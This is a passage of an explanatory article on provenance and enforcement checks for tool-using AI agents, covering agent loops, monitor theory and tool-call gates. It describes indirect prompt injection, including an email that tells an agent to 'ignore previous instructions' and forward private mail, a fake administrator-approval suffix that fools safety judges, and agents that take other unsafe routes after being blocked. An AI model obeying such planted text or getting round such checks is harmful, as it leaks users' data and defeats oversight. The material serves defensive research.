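# Pre-execution, runtime and post-hoc provenance checks for tool-using AI agents

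## What is a provenance check, and when can it be made?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it can request actions and read their results. Its tools are functions, such as a mailbox search or a web browser, that let it read private data, send messages and change other systems. A provenance check tests where an action came from, meaning who authorised it and which data shaped it. Software can run the check before the action takes effect, when it can still stop an email from being sent, for example. Someone can also run it later on a record of what happened, to establish that the email was sent and perhaps why.

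*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides an agent's tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something outside the agent. It lists incidents in which attackers reached private GitHub repositories or used web agents to get into people's bank accounts. Such attacks often need both kinds of tool. A retrieval tool brings in hostile text, an execution tool does the damage, and each call may look ordinary on its own.

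### The agent loop

The ordinary software around the model is the harness. It assembles what the model reads, executes what the model requests, and can record or refuse those requests. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a description of the company's coding agent, uses the word in the same sense. A run goes through these steps:

1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will see: the developer's instructions, the user's request, a description of each available tool, and everything that has happened in the run so far.
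2. The model reads the context and returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments.
3. If the model has returned a tool call, the harness runs the function.
4. The harness appends the result to the context and goes back to step 2.

The loop ends when the model returns an answer without a tool call. OpenAI notes that this answer may be a question to the user.

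The model only produces text, and the harness identifies the tool call in that text by its format. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a Microsoft paper with a formal model of the loop, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) stress that the application is responsible for executing or declining the requested call. Ordinary code can therefore always block a call before it takes effect.

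The weak spot is step 4, where the harness puts tool results into the same context as the user's instructions. Each message has a role label (system, user, assistant or tool), but the model receives the whole conversation as a single string, and nothing in the loop forces it to treat a tool result only as information.

### Indirect prompt injection

Attackers exploit this weakness by hiding instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this technique indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat and against code-completion engines. They attributed the problem to the way applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions". The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's system. They can put the instructions on a web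 page, even in text that human readers can't see, or email them to a particular victim.

Costa and colleagues illustrate the danger with an office task. A user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about the progress of Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails, from an outsider, contains instructions to ignore previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to the outsider's address. The agent should call one tool to read the emails, write the summary, and call a second tool to send it to the manager. If the attack works, the agent calls the same two tools in the same order, but the send tool receives the outsider's address and a private email as the body.

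A plain log of either run shows a mailbox read and then a sent email. It may well include the recipient's address, but it does not show where that address came from. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how researchers record and trace agent runs. In their example, an agent reads a web page and later sends an email, and the log does not show whether the recipient, subject and body came from the page, the user's instruction or the model's own reasoning.

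Searching the user's request for the recipient's address does not distinguish the hijacked run from the honest one. The search finds nothing in either case, because the user wrote "my manager" and the agent had to find the address elsewhere, perhaps in a staff directory or in the signature of one of the emails. Flagging every message shaped by untrusted text would flag the honest run too, since the user wants the emails to shape the summary. The problem in the hijacked run is that an outsider's text determined the recipient and what to send. To separate the two runs, a check has to trace individual arguments of the call back to their origins.

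In this example the attacker controls only one email. Costa and colleagues assume throughout that the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. That assumption does not hold for every agent, because the names and descriptions of third-party tools can contain malicious instructions, which Kim and colleagues count as a separate route of attack. A record that begins with the user's first message can therefore miss a possible source of an action.

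### From a trace to provenance

A trace is the set of recorded events of a run: instructions, model outputs, tool calls, results, and reads and writes of the agent's memory. Provenance consists of the recorded relations between those events and data. *PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards consortium W3C, is a standard vocabulary for these relations that predates AI agents. It distinguishes entities, such as a file or an email, from activities, which take place over time and act on entities. It uses "agent" for anyone or anything that bears responsibility for an activity, including people and organisations.

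An activity uses an entity when it begins to draw on that entity, and generates one when it finishes producing it. One entity derives from another when it is a transformation or update of the other, or was built based on it. In the Project X run, the mailbox read generates a result that contains the emails. The next query to the model uses that result together with the user's request, and generates a send call with a recipient and a body. The send operation then uses both arguments. The most important question is whether the recipient derives from the outsider's email.

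A chain of use and generation is necessary for derivation but not sufficient. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas. The artist used the paint and generated a painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. The standard deliberately leaves open how to determine whether such a chain involves derivation. This is a serious limitation for language models, because every query uses the entire context, so the chain links each output to everything in that context, whether or not the output derives from it. If the honest agent finds the manager's address in a directory after reading the emails, the chain connects that address to the outsider's email, just as it connects the attacker's address to that email in the hijacked run.

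A cautious system can treat everything the model writes as if it derived from everything the model has read, accepting that this overestimates the links between them. Costa and colleagues' basic design does this with labels, which mark how far data is trusted or who may read it. The alternative is to look for evidence about each link between what the model read and what it wrote.

An earlier item can influence an agent's step without leaving any derived text in it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that runs a certain tool if an email mentions the word "urgent". The email controls the action, but the tool call may contain none of the email's text. To cover such cases, Wang and colleagues keep PROV's "use", "generate" and "derive" relations and add others, including "depend-on", which links a step to whatever shaped its arguments or behaviour. A step depends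 on an earlier item if it would have turned out differently without that item. Wang and colleagues also distinguish influence from justification, since a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it.

### Instrumented, inferred and declared relations

Two entries in a provenance record can look alike but deserve very different degrees of belief, so Wang and colleagues label each recorded relation with its origin.

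An instrumented relation is one that the harness records as the event happens. Use and generation are always instrumented, because the harness logs which messages it passed to the model and which call came back. Anyone who has the log can read the relation from it.

An inferred relation is a judgement by a model, a person or an analysis program. Dependence is always inferred, because logs don't record what would have happened if an item had been different. Inferring it takes a further procedure, such as replay (running a step again with one item changed) or information-flow tracking. The survey describes inferred relations as assigned after the event, but information-flow tracking operates while the agent is running, so the category is better defined by the type of evidence than by timing.

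A declared relation is one that the agent itself reports. If the hijacked agent reports that it took the recipient from the user's contacts, that is a declaration, and so is any reasoning the model writes out before a call. Wang and colleagues rank declaration as the weakest origin for a relation, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory entry without reporting it. Declarations are even less reliable during an attack, because they come from the component that the attacker has influenced.

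Recording every token instead of every step shows in more detail what the model read and wrote, but it still establishes only use and generation. An operator who wants to know why the agent chose a recipient needs a way to test what that choice depended on, which a more detailed log often doesn't provide. A finding that one email "caused" one tool call should also say how it was reached, so that readers don't mistake a judgement for an observation.

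### When the trace is collected and when it is checked

Wang and colleagues divide tracing into four kinds according to when it happens. Pre-execution checks can block unauthorised actions. Runtime tracing helps enforce policies (rules that state which actions or data flows are allowed) while the agent works. Post-hoc tracing is used for audit and diagnosis, and continuous tracing is used for agents with persistent memory or very long tasks. Their survey covers 71 works, found by following citations from fifteen starting points. Of these, 17 are preprints that have not been peer reviewed, with a cluster in runtime enforcement and information-flow auditing. The division is a useful summary of how researchers have approached the problem, but weaker evidence of how well each approach works.

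The survey's timing category covers both when a trace is collected and when somebody uses it. A single label cannot always describe both, as two systems show.

The survey classes FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, as a runtime system. FIDES attaches labels to messages, tool calls and results, and carries them forward to whatever the model produces next. When the model proposes a tool call, the agent loop executes it only if the labels satisfy the policy. FIDES collects provenance throughout the run but decides immediately before each call, so it is also a pre-execution check.

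The survey lists NeuroTaint (Cai and colleagues) as post-hoc. NeuroTaint reads the full log of a finished run and reconstructs paths from sources to sinks. A source is a tool whose result may contain an attacker's content, such as the mailbox read, and a sink is a tool whose call may have a security-relevant effect, such as the send. The logged events occurred during the run, and they are largely the same kind of events that FIDES labels.

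| System | What it collects during the run | When it checks | What follows from a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Labels on messages, tool calls and results | Just before each tool call | The call does not run |
| NeuroTaint | A log of prompts, stated reasoning, tool calls, results and memory operations | After the run | The user receives a flagged path from source to sink |

In the hijacked Project X run, FIDES would block a send to an outside address because the context contains an untrusted email. NeuroTaint could report the path from that email to the send call, but only after the private message had gone. The timing of a check also affects how much uncertainty is acceptable. NeuroTaint gives each taint label, which ties a piece of data to an untrusted source, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and leaves the user to confirm whether a flagged flow was harmful. An auditor can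 take time to examine a doubtful link, but FIDES has to allow or refuse the call before the run can continue, and a wrong decision could block a legitimate task or leak an email.

A check comes "before" or "after" only relative to a particular call. When the agent proposes to send the summary, it has already read the mailbox, so a check at that moment can stop the send but not the read. That does no harm in this example, because reading the mailbox reveals nothing to the outsider. A web search can reveal information, because it sends the query to someone else's server. Costa and colleagues place their check before tool calls because they regard queries to the model and answers to the user as inconsequential. They note that a designer who cannot assume this can check every action the planner proposes, including these queries and answers.

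The survey's fourth kind, continuous tracing, concerns how long collection lasts. Cai and colleagues test a case in which an agent stores a confidential financial forecast in its memory and, three days later in a new session, copies the figures into a report. The check could happen before the agent writes the report or a month afterwards, but either way it depends on a mark that the system attached to the forecast in the first session and kept.

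### Least privilege and complete mediation

Some checks need no trace. For example, a fixed list of permitted tools can be applied to the proposed call alone. Such a list follows from design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) and that security engineers still use. Least privilege means that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. Complete mediation means that "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." A harness is well placed to satisfy complete mediation, provided that every tool call has to pass through it. Least privilege would also have helped in the Project X case, since an agent allowed to write only to colleagues cannot write to an outsider. It would not have been enough, because the task requires some permission to send, and a planted instruction could have named the wrong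 colleague. Saltzer and Schroeder add that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. This is hard with an agent because legitimate and hijacked calls both come from the same model under the same user's account, so they can be distinguished only by provenance, not by the requester's identity.

The 1975 paper also contains early forms of the other two approaches. It mentions ADEPT, a system that did a simple form of runtime tracking by giving every output file the highest secrecy classification among the data that had gone into it. It also discusses "compromise recording", the idea that a reliable record of a breach can sometimes substitute for prevention. For example, if a flimsy filing cabinet has an unbreakable padlock, a thief can still get the papers, but the next legitimate user will see the damage. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that computer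 systems rarely relied on this, because a break-in usually leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can undo the logical damage and remove the system's own records of the tampering.

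## What can each kind of check enforce in principle?

No check that runs before an action can enforce every policy, however good the software is. Some policies concern events that haven't happened yet, and others concern what the agent would have done in a different situation. Computer scientists worked out most of these limits for ordinary programs, and two papers from 2026 apply them to agents.

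### Safety properties

The theory treats a run as a sequence of actions. An agent's actions are mainly its tool calls with their arguments, and the sequence can also include outside events, such as an email arriving. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only watch one run step by step and halt the program when the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and most operating-system access controls work this way.

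Such a monitor has no information about other possible runs or about the rest of the current one. Schneider concluded that it can enforce a policy only under three conditions:

- The policy applies to each run on its own, without reference to other runs.
- If the beginning of a run violates the policy, so does every continuation. The program might stop at any time, so the monitor can't let a bad beginning pass in the hope that later steps will repair it.
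- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets these conditions is called a safety property, a technical term that doesn't necessarily involve harm. "Never transfer more than £500 at once" is a safety property, because a specific transfer violates it and nothing afterwards can undo the violation. "Every customer who pays eventually receives the service" is not a safety property, because the service may still arrive however long the customer has waited. Schneider's result shows that a monitor that only watches and halts can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them.

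He described these monitors as automata, machines with a set of states and rules for moving between them. One of his examples is easily adapted to an agent that must not send external messages after reading a confidential file. The automaton needs two states and starts in "not read".

| Current state | Agent reads a confidential file | Agent sends an external message | Any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
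| Not read | Allow, move to "read" | Allow | Allow |
| Read | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

Suppose the agent emails a supplier, reads a confidential price list, and then tries to email the supplier again. The automaton allows the first message and refuses the second, even if the two are identical. A check based only on the proposed call could not treat them differently. The automaton stores only whether the agent has read a confidential file, which is a very simple form of runtime tracking.

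The operator wants to keep the file's contents secret, but the automaton enforces a stricter rule that also blocks messages unrelated to the file. Schneider noted that monitors said to prevent information flow always enforce such a rule, which blocks some harmless behaviour along with the flow.

The automaton also works only if the harness classifies every action correctly. Schneider warned that a system may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all. For an agent, those ways include web searches. The automaton's state must also be stored where the agent's tools cannot write, so the agent cannot alter it.

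### Monitors that hold actions back

A monitor can halt a program, suppress one of its actions, or insert an action on its behalf. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) models monitors with these abilities as edit automata and sets two requirements for enforcement. Soundness means that all observable behaviour obeys the policy. Transparency means that the monitor preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the policy, which rules out a monitor that blocks everything.

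Under these requirements, monitors that can only accept an action or halt the program enforce exactly the safety properties, if a run with no actions is legal and a computer can decide whether any finite run is legal. Edit automata can enforce more properties because they hold back doubtful actions, let the program continue as if the actions had happened, and release them once the sequence turns out to be legal.

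*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) illustrates the difference between the two kinds of monitor with the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. This is not a safety property, because an unconfirmed payment can always be confirmed later. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding each payment until the program confirms it, so a payment that is never confirmed is never made.

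Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method works for a large class of policies, which they call renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a policy exactly when it reaches a legal point infinitely often, so the monitor always gets another chance to release the actions it has held. The rule that every opened file must eventually be closed is not a renewal property, because a program could always open the next file before closing the last one. Every file would eventually be closed, but after the first file is opened, at least one would always be open.

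The method fails when an action must reach the outside world before the program can continue. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email, where a monitor cannot wait for the reply before deciding whether to send the message. Agents often run into this limit because the harness returns every tool result to the model. A harness can queue outgoing messages while the agent finishes a report. But if the agent's next step depends on a supplier's reply, the harness must either send the message or stop the task. Reads have the same problem, since the harness cannot hold back a read and still supply the contents.

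### Actions that a monitor can only observe

Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, distinguished controllable actions, which a monitor can prevent, from actions that it can only observe. The passing of time is the clearest case of the latter. In their model the monitor receives a tick for every unit of time, and they compare two policies:

- After a failure, no login may take place for at least three time units.
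- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, unless the system stops in the meantime.

Both are safety properties, because each violation happens at a definite moment. The monitor can enforce the login rule by noting the failure, counting ticks and refusing any login that comes too early. It cannot enforce the delivery rule, because a clock tick completes the violation and the monitor can only record the tick, not prevent it. Basin and colleagues therefore narrowed the definition of safety, so that a violation must come from an action the monitor can prevent. Schneider had already pointed out that a limit in program steps is enforceable but the same limit in seconds is not, because halting the program stops the step count but not the clock.

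An agent's tool calls are controllable if the harness executes them. The clock, incoming messages, and a user's decision to withdraw permission are only observable. A check before each payment can enforce the rule "Make no payment more than ten minutes after approval", which resembles the login rule. "Delete the downloaded customer file within an hour" resembles the delivery rule, because refusing calls will not make the agent delete the file.

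A harness with its own permission to delete the file could do so shortly before the deadline, inserting an action as an edit automaton does. This works for simple duties that ordinary software can carry out, but not for a duty such as writing a careful answer to a complaint within an hour, where the harness could at best send a standard reply.

### Hyperproperties and non-interference

A policy can also concern how separate runs relate to each other. Suppose a purchasing agent reads a confidential note about whether its company will close a factory, then asks two suppliers, Alder and Birch, for quotes. The policy permits the agent to read the note, contact both suppliers, and use the standard request text.

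| Step | Run 1: the factory stays open | Run 2: the factory will close |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the note | Read the note |
| 2 | Ask Alder for a quote | Ask Birch for a quote |
| 3 | Ask Birch for a quote | Ask Alder for a quote |

If the agent always behaves like this, anyone who can find out which message arrived first learns one secret bit, even though the messages contain nothing from the note. Neither run looks wrong on its own, because the agent has to message one supplier first.

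The agent has violated non-interference, the requirement that secret inputs must not affect what outsiders can observe. In its strict form, any two runs with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs, whatever the secrets are. Non-interference is a hyperproperty, a rule about a set of runs taken together, and specifically a 2-safety property, because two finite runs are enough to show a violation.

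The strict form is too demanding for a language model that samples its output at random. An agent that chose the order by tossing a coin would violate it without revealing anything. A looser form requires only that the outputs be statistically independent of the secret. Under this form, a monitor that halts runs can create a leak. If the agent tosses a coin and the monitor halts every run that doesn't match one of the two columns above, the order of the messages will reveal the secret. Halting more runs can never violate a safety property, which is one reason methods designed for safety properties do not carry over.

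An examiner with many finished traces can look for pairs of runs that differ only in the secret. Under the strict form, one pair like the one in the table proves a violation. Finding many pairs whose runs agree doesn't prove compliance, because the system may be capable of runs that nobody has observed, as Bonakdarpour, Sánchez and Schneider (2018) explain in *Monitoring Hyperproperties by Combining Static Analysis and Runtime Verification*. For example, the purchasing agent might reverse the order only when there are three suppliers.

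If the agent behaves at random, a single differing pair could be due to chance, so the examiner has to repeat the runs with each value of the secret. Ten runs with each value are enough to expose the behaviour in the table, since coin tosses would split that cleanly only about twice in a million attempts. Rare leaks are much harder to find. If the agent leaked in one run in a hundred, 80 runs would show no leak about 45% of the time. Ordinary logs are unlikely to contain suitable pairs, because two users seldom make the same request in circumstances that differ only in the secret, so the examiner usually has to create the pairs by rerunning the agent.

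Some versions of non-interference are even harder to check. One requires that for every run there is another possible run in which the secret has a dummy value and outsiders observe the same outputs. An examiner who cannot find the matching run doesn't know whether it is impossible or just hasn't occurred. Bonakdarpour and colleagues show that for virtually all policies of this "for every run there is another" type, observation alone can establish neither compliance nor violation. They suggest using a model of the system, derived from its code, to supply the missing runs. In an experiment in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025), a monitor that used only observed traces falsely reported violations of a related policy, and adding constructed traces corrected the error. Code analysis can model a harness in this way, but it cannot produce a usable list of what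 a language model might write.

### What a gate before each tool call can enforce

Ray applies the theory to a gate between an agent and its tools. The gate allows each proposed call, blocks it or replaces it with another, and no action can be undone once it has happened. His example is an assistant with access to email and payments. It must not email personal data to anyone outside an approved list, must keep its transfers to any one recipient below a daily cap, and must send nothing after the user revokes its access.

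His main theorem assumes that the gate receives correct answers to the factual questions in its policy, such as whether a recipient is on the approved list. A gate that follows fixed rules can then enforce a policy, without interfering in any compliant run, if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory is sufficient to recognise every acceptable beginning of a run. For the daily cap, the memory must hold a running total for each recipient.

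If a policy is not a safety property, it forbids some endless run even though every finite sequence of steps that begins that run also begins a permitted one. The gate must not interfere with permitted runs, so it has to allow each step and therefore allows the whole forbidden run.

An edit automaton can enforce the payment rule, but the gate cannot. The gate must let the payment through because the confirmation may follow, and if it never does, the money has already gone. Substituting a different call does not help. An operator can often change the rule to require confirmation before payment. The new rule is a safety property, but it also forbids some runs that the old one permitted.

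Rules about the order of calls fit the theorem well. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents AGENT-C, a system that constrains a model's output so that its calls follow such rules, and reports 100% conformance on several benchmarks. That is plausible for formal rules over well-defined calls, but the rules may not express what the operator meant. The paper reports that language models can write the rules from ordinary text. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, is less encouraging about such translation in general. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

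A wrong rule can also be hard to find by analysis. Ray proves that if a policy language includes two counters that can go down as well as up, no algorithm can decide for every policy whether it forbids anything. An algorithm can decide this for a more limited language that still covers caps, quotas and revocation.

### Checks that make mistakes

The assumption of correct answers fails for questions such as whether an email contains personal data. The gate then needs a judge, a classifier that is often another language model. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical statistical result, to show that the information available to a judge determines the best possible trade-off between missed violations and wrongly blocked actions, and that combining judges with the same information cannot improve it. Misses also accumulate over a run. If a judge misses each violation with 5% probability,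 independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten attempted violations gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

More information can improve the trade-off, and Ray tested whether provenance does. He took the final tool call from 123 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary tasks with injection attacks. For each call he made two versions with identical text that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool result. A judge that sees only the call cannot tell them apart and scores 50%. With the source included, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 56.1%, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 50%. A correct provenance record can therefore supply information missing from the call, but only to a judge capable of using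 it. The test stated the source of each instruction, which in practice the harness would first have to establish.

Ray also examines statistical guarantees. An operator can choose the judge's threshold by testing it on known violations, so that the chance of an unsafe run stays below a limit δ. For a run of H steps, one method limits the miss rate at each step to δ/H. The guarantee depends on future violations resembling the test examples. Meeting the limit can also make the agent useless. With δ at 5%, the thresholds for all 23 judges Ray tested blocked every action.

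An attacker can use inputs that differ from the test examples. If the attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η at any step, the upper limit on the risk over H steps rises from δ to δ + Hη. In a run of ten steps, an increase of ten percentage points pushes that limit above 100%, which makes it meaningless. Ray added a short suffix claiming an administrator's approval to the text that the judges received, and the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges tested. These judges were rating short task instructions without the context of a run, so the results show that the weakness exists but don't measure its size in deployed agents.

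### What happens after a refusal

The theorem about perfect gates assumes that a refusal has no consequences. In a real agent loop, the model usually learns that the call failed and may try something else. Ray shows that records of runs without a gate, even together with the judge's scores, are not enough to determine how well the gate will work. Two agents might behave identically until the gate blocks a call, after which one stops and the other proposes a new violation.

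He then ran an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter model through 949 episodes under each of three conditions.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Completed tasks | Share of calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 25.4% | 0% |
| 7B judge | 3.2% | 24.3% | 12% |
| 3B judge | 0.4% | 18.0% | 78% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks, but only by blocking most calls. The improvement with the larger judge was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, the gate with the larger judge was associated with 29 fewer attacks on some tasks and 22 new attacks on others. Ray takes the new attacks as proof that refusals change later behaviour, but this follows only if the agent would otherwise have repeated its run exactly.

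Dantas and colleagues describe a similar problem in another study, where agents carried out transactions for customers. The safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation, because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers stress that this finding comes from a single study and needs replication. An operator should at least test a gate with the agent running behind it, since a high score on a fixed list of calls may not predict how the gate performs with a running agent.

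### Violations that no single run contains

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies hyperproperties to agent permissions. In its example, a user lets a scheduling assistant share when they are free or busy, but not why. The same slot is busy in two runs. The assistant offers slot 10 when the reason is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 when it is a confidential interview. Both offered slots are free, so every action passes its check, but the two runs together suggest that the assistant's choice depends on the confidential reason.

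The paper turns the user's permission into a condition on any two runs t and t′:

If low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

The declared purpose and other public inputs are low(t), the sensitive context is hi(t), and what the agent discloses is obs(t). The function D extracts the part of the context that the purpose allows the agent to use, here the free and busy times. The function α picks out the aspects of the disclosure that matter, such as the slots and the recipient. In words, two runs that agree on everything the agent may use must disclose the same thing.

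The central theorem is that a monitor detects no violations if it examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. The condition always holds when t and t′ are the same run, so every run complies when considered alone. Flagging any single run would therefore be a false alarm, and a more capable model would not change this.

The theorem does not cover monitors that are allowed to raise false alarms. Such a monitor could block every offer after the assistant has read the reasons for the busy slots. Pandey and colleagues list this as one of three ways to detect violations, along with offline audits that vary the context and monitors that compare runs during operation. Operators can also prevent violations by generating the offer from the free and busy times alone. The offer then cannot leak the reasons, but this requires an extra execution and gives up any legitimate benefit from the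 hidden context.

The paper proves that for agents that behave randomly, even comparing runs gives only statistical evidence. It also finds that, judging by their designs, none of six published safeguards compares runs. One of them, FIDES, protects secret data that flows into an argument (a guarantee called explicit secrecy) but not a choice that the data has influenced.

In an experiment, nine language models judged the actions of the two scheduling runs one at a time. Eight never blocked an action in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked one in three of its 30 trials. When the same models received both runs together, eight flagged the violation in all 30 trials, and the other flagged it in 17 of 30. The paper doesn't report how often they would flag a harmless pair, so the experiment shows that the models notice a difference between runs, but not that they can distinguish a leak from an arbitrary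 choice between two free slots.

A second experiment tested a violation that can be detected without comparing runs. An agent based on Qwen3-30B, an openly available model, could share calendar details in several small steps, each acceptable by itself. It exceeded the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose made little difference, with 20 failures. A guard that kept a running total of the agent's disclosures prevented all the failures and blocked none of the harmless control runs. An automaton with a counter can enforce this limit because the total depends only on the history of one run.

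The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the scheduling leak and found none in 80 trials, which means the failure rate is at most 3.7% with 95% confidence. Their first analysis had reported a significant leak, but only because the software counted a difference in wording when the offered slots were identical. This kind of audit depends on a sensible choice of α, and the paper acknowledges that specifying D and α for realistic tasks can take considerable human judgement.

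### How well the assumptions fit real agents

The assumption that a monitor can intercept every action fits a harness with a fixed set of narrow tools better than it fits a coding agent. A single shell command can start a program that reads files and contacts a server, and the harness may have access only to the text of the command. In that case, the operator also needs controls inside the environment where the program runs.

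Ray's assumption that actions are permanent is realistic for emails and many payments, but too pessimistic for drafts and files with saved earlier versions, where actions can be undone. His assumption that answers are correct holds for amounts, times and approved recipients, provided the harness gets them from trusted software. It is much less secure when the question is whether an outsider's email influenced an argument, because the answer is itself an inference about the model.

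The table applies these results to the three kinds of check. "Prevent" means that the check stops every violation and never refuses a compliant run, assuming it has correct facts and can stop the relevant calls. The pre-execution column assumes that the check has only the proposed call, and the runtime column assumes that it can also use the history of the run.

| Type of policy | Example | Pre-execution check | Runtime tracking | Post-hoc check |
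|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | No transfer above £500 | Prevent | Prevent | Detect |
| History of one run | No external message after reading a confidential file | Neither | Prevent | Detect |
| Obligation with a deadline | Delete the customer file within an hour | Neither | Detect; prevent only if the harness can delete the file itself | Detect |
| Relation between runs | The order of messages must not depend on a secret | Neither | Neither, unless it compares runs | Detect from suitable runs, but never prove absence from a sample |

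## What can be decided before a tool call runs?

When an agent proposes a tool call, the harness can run it, refuse it or ask a person. It needs a policy to choose between these, and existing systems differ mainly in where they get one. Some use rules an operator wrote in advance. Others take the policy from the user's request, from what the harness has already authorised in the same run, or from records of the agent's normal behaviour.

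### The steps of a check

A pre-execution check has four steps:

1. The harness intercepts the call before the tool runs.
2. It reads the name of the tool and the value of each argument.
3. It looks for the authority for the call, such as a rule or a user's request that covers this tool with these arguments.
4. It allows the call, refuses it, or holds it until a person decides.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run. A small library modifies the software that connects the application to the model. When the model returns a tool call, the library pauses the agent and sends the call to a separate server. The server extracts all text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, because an attacker can hide a harmful command deep inside a structured argument. It treats any call with deeper nesting as suspicious. The firewall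 checks only calls that pass through the library, so a program can avoid it by contacting a tool directly.

Finding the authority is usually the hardest step, as the two emails in the Project X example show. The table assumes that the honest agent found the manager's address in a staff directory and that the harness kept every tool result.

| Part of the call | Honest email | Hijacked email |
|---|---|---|
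| Tool | Send email, as the user requested | Send email, as the user requested |
| Recipient | The address that the directory gives for the user's manager | An address that appears only in an outsider's email |
| Body | A summary of the project emails | A private email that the user did not ask to send |
| Verdict | Allow | Refuse |

The harness can refuse the hijacked email based on the recipient alone, provided it accepts the manager's address from the directory but not from the mailbox. The user didn't mention either source. If the honest agent had taken the address from an email signature, both addresses would have come from the mailbox, and the harness could not tell the calls apart by checking only which tool supplied the address. It would have to look up the manager itself or ask the user.

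The body is harder to check than the recipient, because a summary is new text and the harness has no list of permitted summaries. If the planted instruction had told the agent to add a colleague's salary to the summary for the manager, the tool and the recipient would both still be correct. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested permissions for single calls and reports as a limitation that they cannot inspect sensitive content sent to an authorised destination as an ordinary argument.

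### Why permission to use a tool is not enough

Many permission systems only list the tools an agent may use. Such a list cannot distinguish between the two Project X emails, because both use the send tool. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this attack within-tool hijacking. The attacker keeps the tool the user wanted but changes a sensitive argument, such as the recipient, amount or file path.

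The paper sorts all 629 combinations of a user task and an attack in AgentDojo by the tools they need. In 524 of them, the attack needs at least one tool that the user's task does not. In 85, the attack is within-tool, meaning it uses only tools that the task already needs. The remaining 20 contain no comparable tool call. A list that allowed only the tools each task needs would therefore block the 524 but none of the 85. Within-tool attacks are most common in the banking tasks, where they make up 42 of 144 combinations. These proportions describe the benchmark, and a real attacker who knew that permissions applied only to tools would choose a within-tool attack whenever possible.

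An agent can also get arguments wrong when there is no attacker. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake. An agent may choose the wrong tool, for example by sending Daniel $30 when the user wanted to request $30 from him, or it may choose the right tool but fill in values that do not match the request. A list of tools might catch the first kind of mistake but not the second.

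### Rules written in advance

*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a small language for writing rules, each with a triggering event, one or more conditions, and a response. For example, when the agent starts a financial transaction, a rule can check whether the amount exceeds a threshold and, if so, require the user's confirmation. Rules like this are easy to read and give predictable results, but a rule about amounts doesn't check whether the payee is the right one. An operator could add a list of permitted payees, but would have to write it before knowing what the user will ask for. The developers implemented the system for agents that run code, control robots and drive vehicles. Dantas and colleagues rate the study's risk of bias as moderate, their rating for peer-reviewed work that has clear methods but relies on selected benchmarks and lacks independent replication.

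*AgentBound* (Bühler et al., 2025) restricts what the servers that supply an agent's tools can access. Many agents connect to these servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and thousands of MCP servers run with unrestricted access to their host computers. AgentBound gives each server a list of permissions, much as Android does for phone apps, and enforces it without changing the server. In a study of the 296 most popular servers, software generated these permissions from source code with 80.9% accuracy. An operator would still have to review them, since a mistake could break a server or give it access it doesn't need. AgentBound blocked most of the threats in several malicious servers. It would be less useful against the hijacked Project X email, because a legitimate mail server needs the same network access to send either message.

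AEGIS extracts the text from each call's arguments, searches it for 22 patterns in seven categories, including database attacks, shell commands and paths to password files, and then applies the operator's own policies. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, all of them legitimate database queries with an "or" condition. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. The 48 attacks are weak evidence because the developers assembled them from documented techniques that closely match the patterns. The developers acknowledge that new variants may get through. None of the patterns refers to the origin of an argument, so AEGIS would probably treat the two Project X emails alike unless the private one contained something like a credit card number.

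### Authority from the user's request

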